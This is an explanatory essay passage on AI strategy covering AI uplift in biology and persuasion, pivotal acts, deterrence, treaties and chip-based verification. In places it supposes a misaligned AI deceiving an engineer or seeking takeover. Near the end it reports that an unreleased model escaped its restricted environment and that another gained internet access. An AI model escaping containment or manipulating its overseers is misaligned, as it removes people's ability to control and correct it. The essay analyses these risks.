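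Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference is far too small to show that AI made people worse. Those with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69% of them managed to grow cells, compared with 55% of the others. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

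The trial could easily have missed an important effect. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is also weak evidence about experts, who are better at spotting an AI's mistakes, and about the much stronger models that came later.

AI helped novices much more when the work was entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, concludes that AI may help considerably more with digital analysis than with laboratory work.

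A trial by the AI developer Reflection suggests the risk is still low, but it is weaker evidence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared how much the company's new model and another model, Kimi K3, helped novices write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection concluded that neither model helped the novices materially, but acknowledged that the study was small and that one participant's result was very different from the others. Such a study can easily miss a real effect.

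The difficulty of laboratory work probably raises the level of ability at which a misaligned AI becomes dangerous, since it would need capable human helpers or good robots to make a weapon. But it also delays the more ambitious stabilising acts, such as scanning brains or making people smarter, which require laboratory work too. Someone trying to help humanity also has to show that the method is safe, which a person making a weapon doesn't.

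### Persuasion

Vendrov's 2022 prediction of a superhumanly persuasive AI within five years has held up quite well for text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, AI systems and human persuaders tried to change people's minds about British political issues.

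The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had time to prepare, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. On a 100-point scale, the debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points more than a conversation about an unrelated topic did, while the AI systems moved them by about 12.9 points more. Practising against the AI narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

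The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can write. It replied in less than a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When it had to write at human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed people's minds more, whether or not the claims were true, and people were very bad at noticing false ones.

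In one experiment, AI was also better than professional fundraisers at getting people to act. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The participants were also strangers who had agreed to chat for a survey, whereas a head of government deciding whether to halt an AI programme would have advisers, strong interests, and perhaps another AI arguing the opposite.

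This makes persuasion more useful for destructive acts than for stabilising ones. A misaligned AI might need to fool only one engineer for ten minutes, even if the engineer had doubts the next day. A government that agrees to restrain AI has to stay convinced for years, through elections and when a rival seems to be cheating. AI persuasion could still help start such an agreement, but other things would have to keep it going.

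### Comparing the two thresholds

There is considerable evidence for Ngo's view that mathematical talent can develop separately from other abilities, since AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis but still plans a six-day research project badly. However, the same systems are gaining several strong skills together. OpenAI reports near-perfect scores for GPT-6 Astra in both mathematics and cybersecurity, and Claude models have been proving theorems, doing alignment research and raising money for charity. This partly supports Yudkowsky's worry that a useful AI will have dangerous skills too. However, companies trained for many of these skills on purpose, so someone might still be able to build a theorem prover that can't hack.

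An act becomes possible only when the last ability it needs arrives. If a stabilising act needs skill at mathematics, hacking and open-ended research, and AI gains these in 2026, 2027 and 2031, the act can't begin until 2031. A destructive act that needs only hacking and persuasion could come as early as 2027, but if it also needs the judgement to plan a long campaign, it might not be possible until 2031 either.

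The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested lacked that judgement and lost track of their instructions. An AI with those weaknesses would probably be bad at both solving alignment and taking over the world. But careful developers and terrorists can both supply the missing judgement themselves, so a weakness in the AI doesn't hold back everyone who uses it.

The companies' own figures need some caution, because AI companies gain from making their products look powerful and choose which successes to publish. The persuasion experiments, the laboratory trial and the work by Kirgis and colleagues are more independent, though one of the laboratory trial's funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But independent tests take time, and the models in the laboratory trial were out of date by the time its results appeared.

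AI has generally improved fastest where it can quickly find out whether it has succeeded. This gives some reason to expect destructive abilities before stabilising ones. An AI can practise breaking into a computer and learn immediately whether it worked, though it can't practise taking over the world. Developers can't quickly find out whether an alignment method will still work on a much more capable system. The contrast is smaller for stabilising acts that rely on monitoring, because inspectors can hide a data centre and see whether their AI finds it.

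## How rivals respond to a planned pivotal act

A plan to stop every rival gives those rivals a reason to act first. In the earlier worked example, the leader's AI can carry out a stabilising act from month 6, and a rival six months behind has a dangerous system in month 10. If the rival learns of the plan and skips safety checks to work 50% faster, it has a dangerous system about three weeks after the leader can first act, instead of four months after. If it steals the leader's AI in month 5, it has a dangerous system before the leader can act. It could also sabotage or bomb the leader's computers.

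### Critch's argument about intentions

In 2022, Critch argued that AI developers shouldn't even intend to shut down their rivals by force. He defined force broadly to include hacking into rivals' systems to destroy their data, sending tiny robots to break their hardware, threatening them, and using AI-written media campaigns to get them closed by legal means. Many people he met at effective altruism and rationalist events joked about such plans, but at least a dozen were serious.

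He expected that intending a pivotal act would damage an organisation years before it had AGI. Its staff would find it hard to work in good faith with people whose projects they meant to destroy, and other institutions would stop supporting the organisation. As it grew, its members would know one another less well, some would leave for competitors, and newcomers who questioned the plan would seem disloyal. If the organisation got a powerful system, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them, and might do something rash.

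Other developers would hear about the plan, for instance from former employees. They would conclude that the winner takes everything, and would race to keep some control over the future and try out their own ideas about safety. They might even fear for their lives, since an attack on their hardware could accidentally hurt them. Critch thought the racing and the fear would make everyone more desperate and less careful.

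Critch gave no data for these predictions about how people behave. Armies plan attacks on other countries and still stay disciplined and work with allies. His point about staff turnover is stronger, because a company whose engineers often change jobs will struggle to keep such a plan secret. Denying the plan might not help much, since rivals also have reason to fear a developer that clearly could destroy their hardware, even if it has no plan to do so.

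Critch accepted that one safe AGI wouldn't protect humanity from later, unsafe ones, but he denied that the first developer therefore has to attack its rivals. He argued that well before the developer has AGI, it will probably have other surprising abilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who hadn't believed they were possible. Those outsiders can then help to bring in regulation.

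He wanted humanity to have tools for an emergency. Devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, without a nuclear explosion, could shut down an AGI that had escaped onto the internet or one that an irresponsible country was building. They would do less damage than bombs. But he opposed AI companies planning to build these tools themselves.

### Politics, factories and time

Yudkowsky replied that Critch's emergency tools sounded "obviously impossible in real life". He challenged Critch to start by getting a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists give viruses new and sometimes more dangerous abilities to study them. He thought this should be vastly simpler than getting governments to prepare for a runaway AGI.

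Virus research is a reasonable test of whether governments will act against a danger before it has hurt many people. But governments may care more about an AI that threatens their own power, and Critch was counting on new evidence to change their minds. One commenter pointed out that it helps to be ready when a shock changes officials' priorities. For example, somebody who already had vaccine factories and trial designs when COVID-19 began could have won approval much faster. The commenter also thought a plan with less political support needs more technical ability, and that any realistic plan needs some of both.

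Another commenter was surprised that people who doubted regulation didn't apply the same doubts to pivotal acts. The commenter thought that factories and supply chains, not intelligence, would limit how fast anyone could carry one out. In the engineering projects they had worked on, thinking of a solution was probably less than 1% of the effort. They argued that to make nanomachines that melt chip factories, an AGI would first have to design new processors, new power supplies, and the machines to make them, and that no existing factory could simply switch to producing these.

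The commenter wrote that standard electronic parts used to take 12 to 15 weeks to arrive, and that some took a year or more during the chip shortage. Engineers usually find mistakes when they test a machine, and then have to order new parts. Four rounds would take about a year with the shorter delivery times and four years with the longer ones, whereas Yudkowsky expected the first builders to have between three months and two years. Meanwhile, people would wonder about the enormous factory, technicians would boast in bars, competitors would offer them huge salaries to switch sides, and a government might seize the AGI.

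A cyberattack wouldn't need a new factory, but the commenter thought it would miss too many targets. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, apparently took two countries to create. Although its makers knew exactly which equipment they were attacking, it destroyed only about 10% of the centrifuges. Centrifuges spin so fast that the wrong commands can make them break apart, which isn't true of GPUs. AI companies also keep spare hardware in storage and offline backups.

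A superintelligence might need fewer rounds of testing than human engineers, or might run many at once. The commenter accepted that a superintelligence could eventually take over the world, but thought it would have to build up the same industrial base first. If the commenter is right, stabilising and destructive acts that depend on new machines would both be delayed, and rivals would probably have months to notice a planned pivotal act and respond.

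### Why a state might race

The most dangerous response would probably come from governments, which may not distinguish between a company's plan and its country's. According to research cited in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), Chinese military researchers treated the superhuman Go play of DeepMind's AlphaGo as a sign of American state power. If a Californian company planned to disable every other AI project, officials in Beijing might well see the plan as the US government's.

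In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) examine the view that a country should try to build AGI before its rivals do. They give each outcome a value for one country, first as supporters of racing see it and then in light of the paper's objections.

| Outcome | Value according to supporters of racing | Value after the objections |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
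| Only this country races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both countries would do better if neither raced than if both did. In the second column, a race between both countries is worth less because it makes catastrophes more likely, and racing alone is worth less because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. The exact numbers are arbitrary, and only their order is supposed to matter.

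Even in the second column, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore also need their claim that a country's choice affects its rival's. If we take the numbers literally, and racing has a 90% chance of provoking the rival to race too, racing is worth 1.2 on average. Holding back is then better only if it lowers the chance that the rival races to below 60%.

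A known plan for a pivotal act makes it harder to justify holding back in the AI race, because the winner would forcibly end the loser's AI programme, and perhaps its independence. If that lowers the value of the worst outcome from 0 to −3, holding back is better only if the rival is less than 30% likely to race.

It may be possible to lower the chance that much, because a full race may not have begun. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, and that researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries. In 2026, Rendall and colleagues found no clear public sign that China was racing to superintelligence. They also noted that the United States had let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be surprising if it were in an all-out race. However, they quote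 President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and if China believes he means it, it may feel forced to compete.

### Whether the winner could impose its will

A leader that attacks another state's AI projects must be able to withstand that state's response, which it could do if it had a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such an advantage is less likely than supporters of racing suppose, partly because it may depend on the size of the lead and not just on reaching a certain level. A country with level-30 AI might overwhelm one with level-15 AI, but not one with level-29 AI. Military strength also depends on large numbers of drones and other weapons, which even very clever AI can't produce immediately.

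A large lead would also be hard to keep. Competitors can train their own systems on a leading model's answers, or steal the model itself. On one five-level scale of computer security, a developer at the top level can hold off the most determined attacks by the most capable states. Experts generally place AI companies at level two or three, and the companies probably couldn't reach level four or five with a few months of hurried work.

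An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, might still give one country an enormous lead. But it would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would have the advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider none of these points conclusive.

A pivotal act requires less than world domination, since the leader only has to stop AI projects, but this limited aim might do little to reassure a nuclear-armed state. If its officials found hostile software spreading through their computers, they might not know whether the target was an AI laboratory or their missile control system. A country that fears losing its nuclear weapons has a reason to use them early. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI could make such confusion more dangerous by helping countries find one another's nuclear weapons and by leaving leaders less time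 to decide.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some people think the threat of attack could be useful. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

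1. If one country tries to build a superintelligence, it threatens the survival of the others, because it may lose control of the AI or use it to dominate them.
2. The others can stop the project by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical attacks on its data centres.
3. This costs them less than an all-out race and is more likely to protect them.
4. Every country expects the others to reason this way, so none of them tries to build a superintelligence.

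If MAIM worked, it would prevent a unilateral pivotal act that needed a superintelligence, because rivals would wreck the project first. It would also hold back careless developers. It could therefore serve part of the purpose of a stabilising act, using only abilities that states already have.

Deterrence probably wouldn't last, however. Better algorithms and chips would undermine it just as they would undermine inspections, because developers would eventually stop needing large data centres that saboteurs can attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could slow AI progress for a while, but find a permanent halt implausible.

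The threat could also become more violent over time. As developers improve their security, perhaps with thousands of AIs finding and fixing software flaws, covert sabotage and cyberattacks may stop working. Very damaging cyberattacks have been rare even in wars between countries with strong cyber forces. States might then be able to threaten one another only with missiles, and could strike the wrong building by mistake.

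Deterrence works only if every important government knows that the others will attack and roughly what would provoke them. Nuclear powers had decades to work this out, and their weapons changed slowly compared with AI. Deterrence might encourage governments to build more dangerous AI, since each would want systems good at seeking power over its rivals. But it could also give researchers more time to solve alignment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't tell which effect would be larger, or whether deterrence or a race is more likely to lead to nuclear war. They think deterrence deserves more study, especially if a catastrophe seems close.

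Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who write about AI policy, are more sceptical. They concluded in 2025 that mutual sabotage of AI "probably won't work". Rendall and colleagues cite them, and Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of the research organisation RAND, to support the view that it's hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war over a nuclear-armed rival's ostensibly harmless activity. If governments wouldn't bomb a data centre, the last resort in MAIM is an empty threat, and a developer with good enough security could ignore it.

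### When a rival might strike first

The same doubt makes a preventive war over AI less likely. In a simple model by Patell and Guest, a country can attack early and accept the losses of a war, *c*, or wait and risk a larger loss, *V*, if its rival gains a decisive advantage and uses it to end the country's independence. If the country thinks this will happen with probability *q*, its expected loss from waiting is *qV*, so it should attack when *q* is greater than *c*/*V*.

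Suppose *V* is 100. If the country would lose 30 by going to war, it should attack once it thinks its rival is more than 30% likely to crush it. If it would lose 90 because the war would be nuclear, it should wait until it thinks the chance is more than 90%. Nuclear weapons can make preventive war very unattractive, but they don't rule it out.

Rendall and colleagues give two further reasons to doubt that a country would attack a rival's AI programme. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to attack, and an attack might not destroy the programme. But Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a country might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if it could see that the rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion.

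Taiwan increases the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China and the United States are already at odds over it. A government that wouldn't start a war over a data centre might take more risks in a crisis over Taiwan if it thought it was losing the AI race. It might also misjudge its chances of winning, since nobody can count AI abilities the way they count missiles, and each side might think its own AI gave it the advantage.

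Rendall and colleagues conclude that an AI race carries three profound dangers: losing the race, starting a war, and losing control of superintelligence. They don't estimate how likely each one is. A plan for a pivotal act links the first two more closely, because a rival that expects the winner to disarm it has more reason to start a war before it loses the race.

### What the winner might do with its power

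Some supporters of racing hope to avoid war by offering China a deal. As Amadori and colleagues describe it, the United States and its allies would first get so far ahead that China knew it couldn't win. They would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in exchange for limits on who may build it. This would be a pivotal act that worked mainly through bargaining, backed by an implicit threat.

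Rendall and colleagues discuss a version of this plan by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It requires the United States to build superintelligence without China attacking first, and then to persuade or intimidate China into accepting its terms. It also assumes that the American government would want a safety agreement once it was winning. Rendall and colleagues say the Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

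Even if the plan worked, power could become dangerously concentrated within the winning country. A president, general or company head might use the AI against fellow citizens. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home, and Amadori and colleagues think it unclear whether the winning country would remain stable. Soldiers and officials can sometimes stop a coup by refusing to take part, but a leader with enough obedient AIs might not need them.

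Solving alignment wouldn't remove this danger, since an aligned AI could serve a dictator. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list misuse of aligned AI as a separate catastrophic risk, and point out that it could arise long after the first AGI, when different people are in charge.

### How a leader could show restraint

If rivals strike because they fear what a leader will do with its advantage, the leader could try to convince them that it won't destroy them. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do this. They claim only that this approach deserves comparison with other ways to prevent a war, not that it's the best one.

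A promise alone is weak evidence of good intentions, because a government that planned to conquer everyone would make it too. Spending a lot of money to prove good intentions doesn't solve this problem, because a government planning conquest has even more to gain from avoiding an early war than a peaceful one does, so it would also spend the money. The promise becomes believable if the government would lose more by breaking it than it would gain from conquest. For example, a government that would gain 100 from conquest and lose only 20 by breaking its promise will break it.

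It is hard to make the penalty large enough. A decisive advantage could make a country so rich and powerful that today's largest penalties would seem trivial. Its leaders may also be replaced, or may come to want different things once they have that much power.

The United States could still begin with fairly ordinary measures. It could appoint leaders known for respecting other countries' sovereignty, keep talking to its rivals, and give Congress more control over the use of force and more information about secret weapons. Current American law lets the president tell only eight members of Congress about some covert operations. Stricter rules might reassure foreign governments and would make it harder for a president to misuse AI at home.

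The wording of such laws would matter. A bill proposed in 2014 would have required the president to consult Congress about combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. It might not have covered an AI-run attack, which could involve no troops and end within an afternoon.

Patell and Guest also consider more speculative ways to make a promise binding:

- The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, that country could seize or destroy the chips.
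- It could build weapons that work only after an enemy has attacked.
- It could install a system that cuts off power to important military data centres if it detects an American first strike.

All of these depend on other countries being able to check that they work and that no secret alternatives exist. A weapon that has to detect whether an attack has happened can also be deceived, by its owner as well as by enemies. A weapon that works only within a certain area would be easier to build, because it only has to detect its own location. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would currently accept such limits on its sovereignty, and aren't sure that it should.

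However, a leader may not need to reassure its rivals completely, because they can't be sure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leader will get one, or that the leader would use it against them. In the example where war means a loss of 30, measures that lowered a rival's estimate of the danger from 40% to 25% would be enough to prevent an attack. The measures might only need to last until the rival caught up.

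Patell and Guest define restraint as not threatening another country's survival. A leader could promise this and still plan to disable every foreign AI project, but its rivals would have to believe it would stop there. One of the strongest guarantees would be to build only AIs that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. Nobody knows how to make AIs refuse reliably. If the leader did build such AIs, they would also refuse to attack foreign data centres, so it would have to give up forcible pivotal acts and could stop foreign projects only with their governments' consent.

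## Stabilising by agreement and shared institutions

If governments could use their existing powers to stop everyone from building superintelligence, the pivotal threshold would be close to zero, and people could stabilise the world before any AI was able to destroy it. The order in which AI gains its abilities would then matter much less than how soon governments acted.

In his 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky said he knew of no act that could do this without superintelligence. He added that any sufficient act would be politically unacceptable, perhaps even to effective altruists, many of whom already worried about AI. In 2025, researchers at his institute, MIRI, published a draft treaty that would rely on people and institutions.

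### Critch's pivotal process

Critch separates a pivotal outcome from the way people bring it about. If one company built his "AI immune system", made up of devices that shut down rogue AI, and imposed it on everyone, that would be a pivotal act. If some states and companies designed the devices and others chose to install them on their own territory, that would be a pivotal process. Critch accepts that the process takes far more coordination and doesn't predict that humanity will manage it, but he thinks it would frighten rival laboratories and armies less than one laboratory's plan to act alone.

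Yudkowsky asked whether the plan included using drones to kill political leaders who opposed the monitoring, and who would control the drones. Another commenter wondered whether every workable strategy has to include a politically unthinkable step. Dividing the work among many institutions doesn't remove such a step, because one of them still has to switch off a machine in a country that has refused to join.

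A commenter defending pivotal acts added that "safer" can mean two things, because a cautious process may be less likely to cause a disaster itself but more likely to let somebody else cause one. The commenter's example was the US Food and Drug Administration, which blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic. This prevented some harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm.

A process with many participants can be sturdy or fragile, depending on how many of them have to succeed. Suppose six institutions each have an independent 80% chance of doing their part. If all six have to succeed, the process has a 26% chance of working, but if any four are enough, it has a 90% chance. Safety rules at several companies are closer to the sturdy case, because one safeguard can catch what another misses. A worldwide ban is closer to the fragile case, because a single large country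 that stays out can still build what the others have banned.

### How much policing a stable world might need

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and big factories, but nobody knew that in advance. If people could have made them from household materials, a tiny minority with destructive motives could have ruined civilisation.

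Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make such devastation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns, and the world can't reliably solve problems that require every state to cooperate. He claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false.

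Bostrom considers two remedies, extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI scans for suspicious behaviour, and officers intervene. Such a system might stop someone from assembling a weapon at home, but Bostrom acknowledges that it would also be very useful to a despot.

If Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, it is what Bostrom calls a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Preventing it will then require more intrusive policing as it becomes easier to build. MIRI's researchers therefore want to restrict research as well as chips.

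### The agreement MIRI's researchers drafted

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would promise not to build superintelligence and to help stop anyone else from building it. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which is almost the same as an AI above the danger threshold. Nobody knows where that threshold is, so the draft sets its limits far below where it might be.

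The main limits apply to the amount of calculation used to train an AI, which developers count in floating-point operations (FLOP):

- Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and could use only methods on an approved list.
- Smaller runs would need no permission.
- For models that already existed when the agreement began, members would ban further training above 10²³ FLOP.

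These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the proposed maximum. People could keep using existing models, and the draft exempts specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. A cluster just under this limit, running at half its top speed, would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴. Its owner could therefore train a model without the required approval fairly easily, but the training that the agreement bans outright would be very slow.

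Limits on computing would soon stop working if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, much faster than the 44-fold improvement over seven years that Ngo mentioned in 2021. After a little over four years at the faster rate, a run too small to require monitoring could match today's largest permitted run. A single discovery can also reduce the computation needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut it by a factor of about seven. The agreement would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes cheating harder to detect.

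#### Verification and enforcement

The coalition would first have to find the world's existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections, whistleblowers and spies. It would then track new chips from the few factories that can make them. To check on research, officials would interview the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills. That group is small enough to keep track of, but doing so would mean watching people who had done nothing wrong, and research ideas are harder to detect than data centres.

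The United States and China would run the coalition's executive council, and surprise inspections would need the council's approval by consensus. Either country could apparently block an inspection of its own facilities, though the other would still have its satellites and intelligence agencies. If a government broke the rules or refused to join, members would start with diplomacy, export controls and sanctions, and could go on to disrupt a project directly. Direct disruption resembles deterrence by sabotage, except that the members would have agreed beforehand on what was forbidden.

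Nuclear treaties are an imperfect precedent. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191 parties and probably reduced the number of nuclear states, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. Humanity survived those failures, but Scher and colleagues think it might not survive one secret superintelligence, so their agreement has to work better than the nuclear treaty did.

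#### How long it would last, and what it would cost

The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could end once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, experts agreed that the methods would work on superintelligence, and a cautious project under worldwide monitoring was ready to proceed. They accept that the agreement may fail before then. Leaders who suspected a secret project might have to decide whether to abandon the treaty and build superintelligence themselves.

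They also list its drawbacks. People would lose benefits from better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could misuse the power to monitor researchers and computers. They answer the last worry by arguing that, without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That is a strong reply if superintelligence is close and controllable, but it won't reassure people who think superintelligence is far away, because they would see the new state powers as an immediate harm with no benefit.

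If the agreement worked until people had a reason to think the danger was over, it would clearly be pivotal, because it would cover every project and leave civilisation intact. Partial versions would be much less effective. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

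The draft may also be insufficient if governments adopt it too late. Its authors thought it would be technically sufficient if adopted in 2025, because its rules mainly prevent training. If somebody has already trained an AI that can cause a catastrophe or do much of AI research by itself, governments must also control how people run it, which is more intrusive.

#### MIRI's change of strategy

In 2017, MIRI expected the dangerous period to end when developers used a minimal aligned AGI for a few engineering tasks. It explained its new approach in a January 2024 strategy update. MIRI now thought that alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent extinction, but it saw some hope in politics because policymakers had begun to discuss the risk more seriously after ChatGPT's release. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that early AGIs may be unable to solve alignment,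 or may not be safe enough to be asked to try.

Scher and colleagues agree that governments don't yet have the will to adopt their treaty, so this doesn't flatly contradict what Yudkowsky said in 2021. But MIRI now thinks that persuading governments is more likely to work than finishing alignment in time. Both tasks are very difficult, and MIRI's pessimism about alignment isn't evidence that persuading governments is feasible.

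### Building verification into chips

Inspectors could do less guarding if chips could report their own activity. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", describe adding a small security processor to each AI chip. The processor would prove to outsiders what the chip had done, and could block work that broke agreed rules. In principle, a government could show that it was complying without handing over its models or data.

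Rival governments would have to trust the processor. They could design one together and justify every choice, or each side could supply its own processor and have the chip lock itself if the two gave different results. An international body would also watch the factories, where cheating might be easiest. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one finished device in every thousand. Inspectors would then have a 63% chance of picking at least one of 1,000 altered chips, but only a 0.1% chance of finding a single altered chip. Sampling can therefore expose a plan to train a secret model on many altered chips, but it would probably miss the one chip a thief might need to copy a powerful model out of a secure facility.

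The system would take time to build and wouldn't cover ordinary chips that people already own. Scher and colleagues think the technology is too immature to rely on at first, so they would begin with inspectors who have physical access.

### When two states would choose to pause

The usual objection to a treaty is that each state does better by racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tests this objection with a game between two states. Each state either races to superintelligence or pauses to make its work as safe as possible.

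A safe win is worth 1. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. Both states lose C in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. The typical estimate for extinction is around 5%, but the estimate for some bad or extremely bad outcome was 31% in an older survey, so 15% is a rough compromise.

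Racing also makes a state faster. Suppose the two are equally capable, W is 1, and the model's measure of technological uncertainty is 0.1. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning, but if only one races, it wins 82% of the time. The model's formulas then give a state these average payoffs:

| Cost of a catastrophe (C) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
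|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

In the world Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, C is 1 and each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. In Trust, C is 3 and each state does better by matching its rival, so a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. In Safe Harmony, C is 10 and each state does better by pausing, even if its rival races. Between equal rivals, a mutual pause becomes stable once C reaches about 1.6 and becomes the only stable outcome above about 8.9.

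The fourth world, Subversion, appears when one state is well ahead. If the gap is 0.2 on the model's scale, the weaker state has a 12% chance of winning when both pause, and racing raises this to 38%. For values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the weaker state races. The leader's restraint still lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 6%.

Verification would help most in the world of Trust. When C is 3, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is more than about 48% likely to pause too, and inspections could give it that confidence. Making defeat less terrible would also help. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the loser keeps something, so a mutual pause between equal rivals becomes stable at a C of about 0.8. This gives a leading country a reason to make the believable promises of restraint that Patell and Guest discuss.

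The model's "pause" differs from the halt in MIRI's draft. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk, and wins. Under a real halt, neither state would win for decades. If a halt were worth 0.5 to each state and a state that cheated was certain to win, cheating would be the better choice unless C was at least 2.3. The result also depends on the 15% risk figure. With a 5% risk, a mutual pause between equal rivals would need a C of about 2.9, because a smaller risk gives states less reason to hold back.

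Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the model also leaves out states' ability to change course over time, leaders' concern about the next election, and the possibility that a loser carries on and builds its own superintelligence. They expect that adding more states would make restraint harder. The model therefore refutes the claim that self-interest always favours racing, but it can't show whether self-interest favours racing for the United States and China.

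That depends on how bad leaders think a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, citing a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But most of the government action they cite dates from 2023 and 2024, and much of it consisted of setting up institutes and issuing declarations, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead in AI.

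### What companies and governments did in 2026

AI companies stopped some of their own work in 2026. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped from its restricted environment. OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model gained limited internet access. Training restarted on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

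Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would postpone the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. Smaller experiments continued. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic was moving well over 100 employees to safety, security and related work, and had dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

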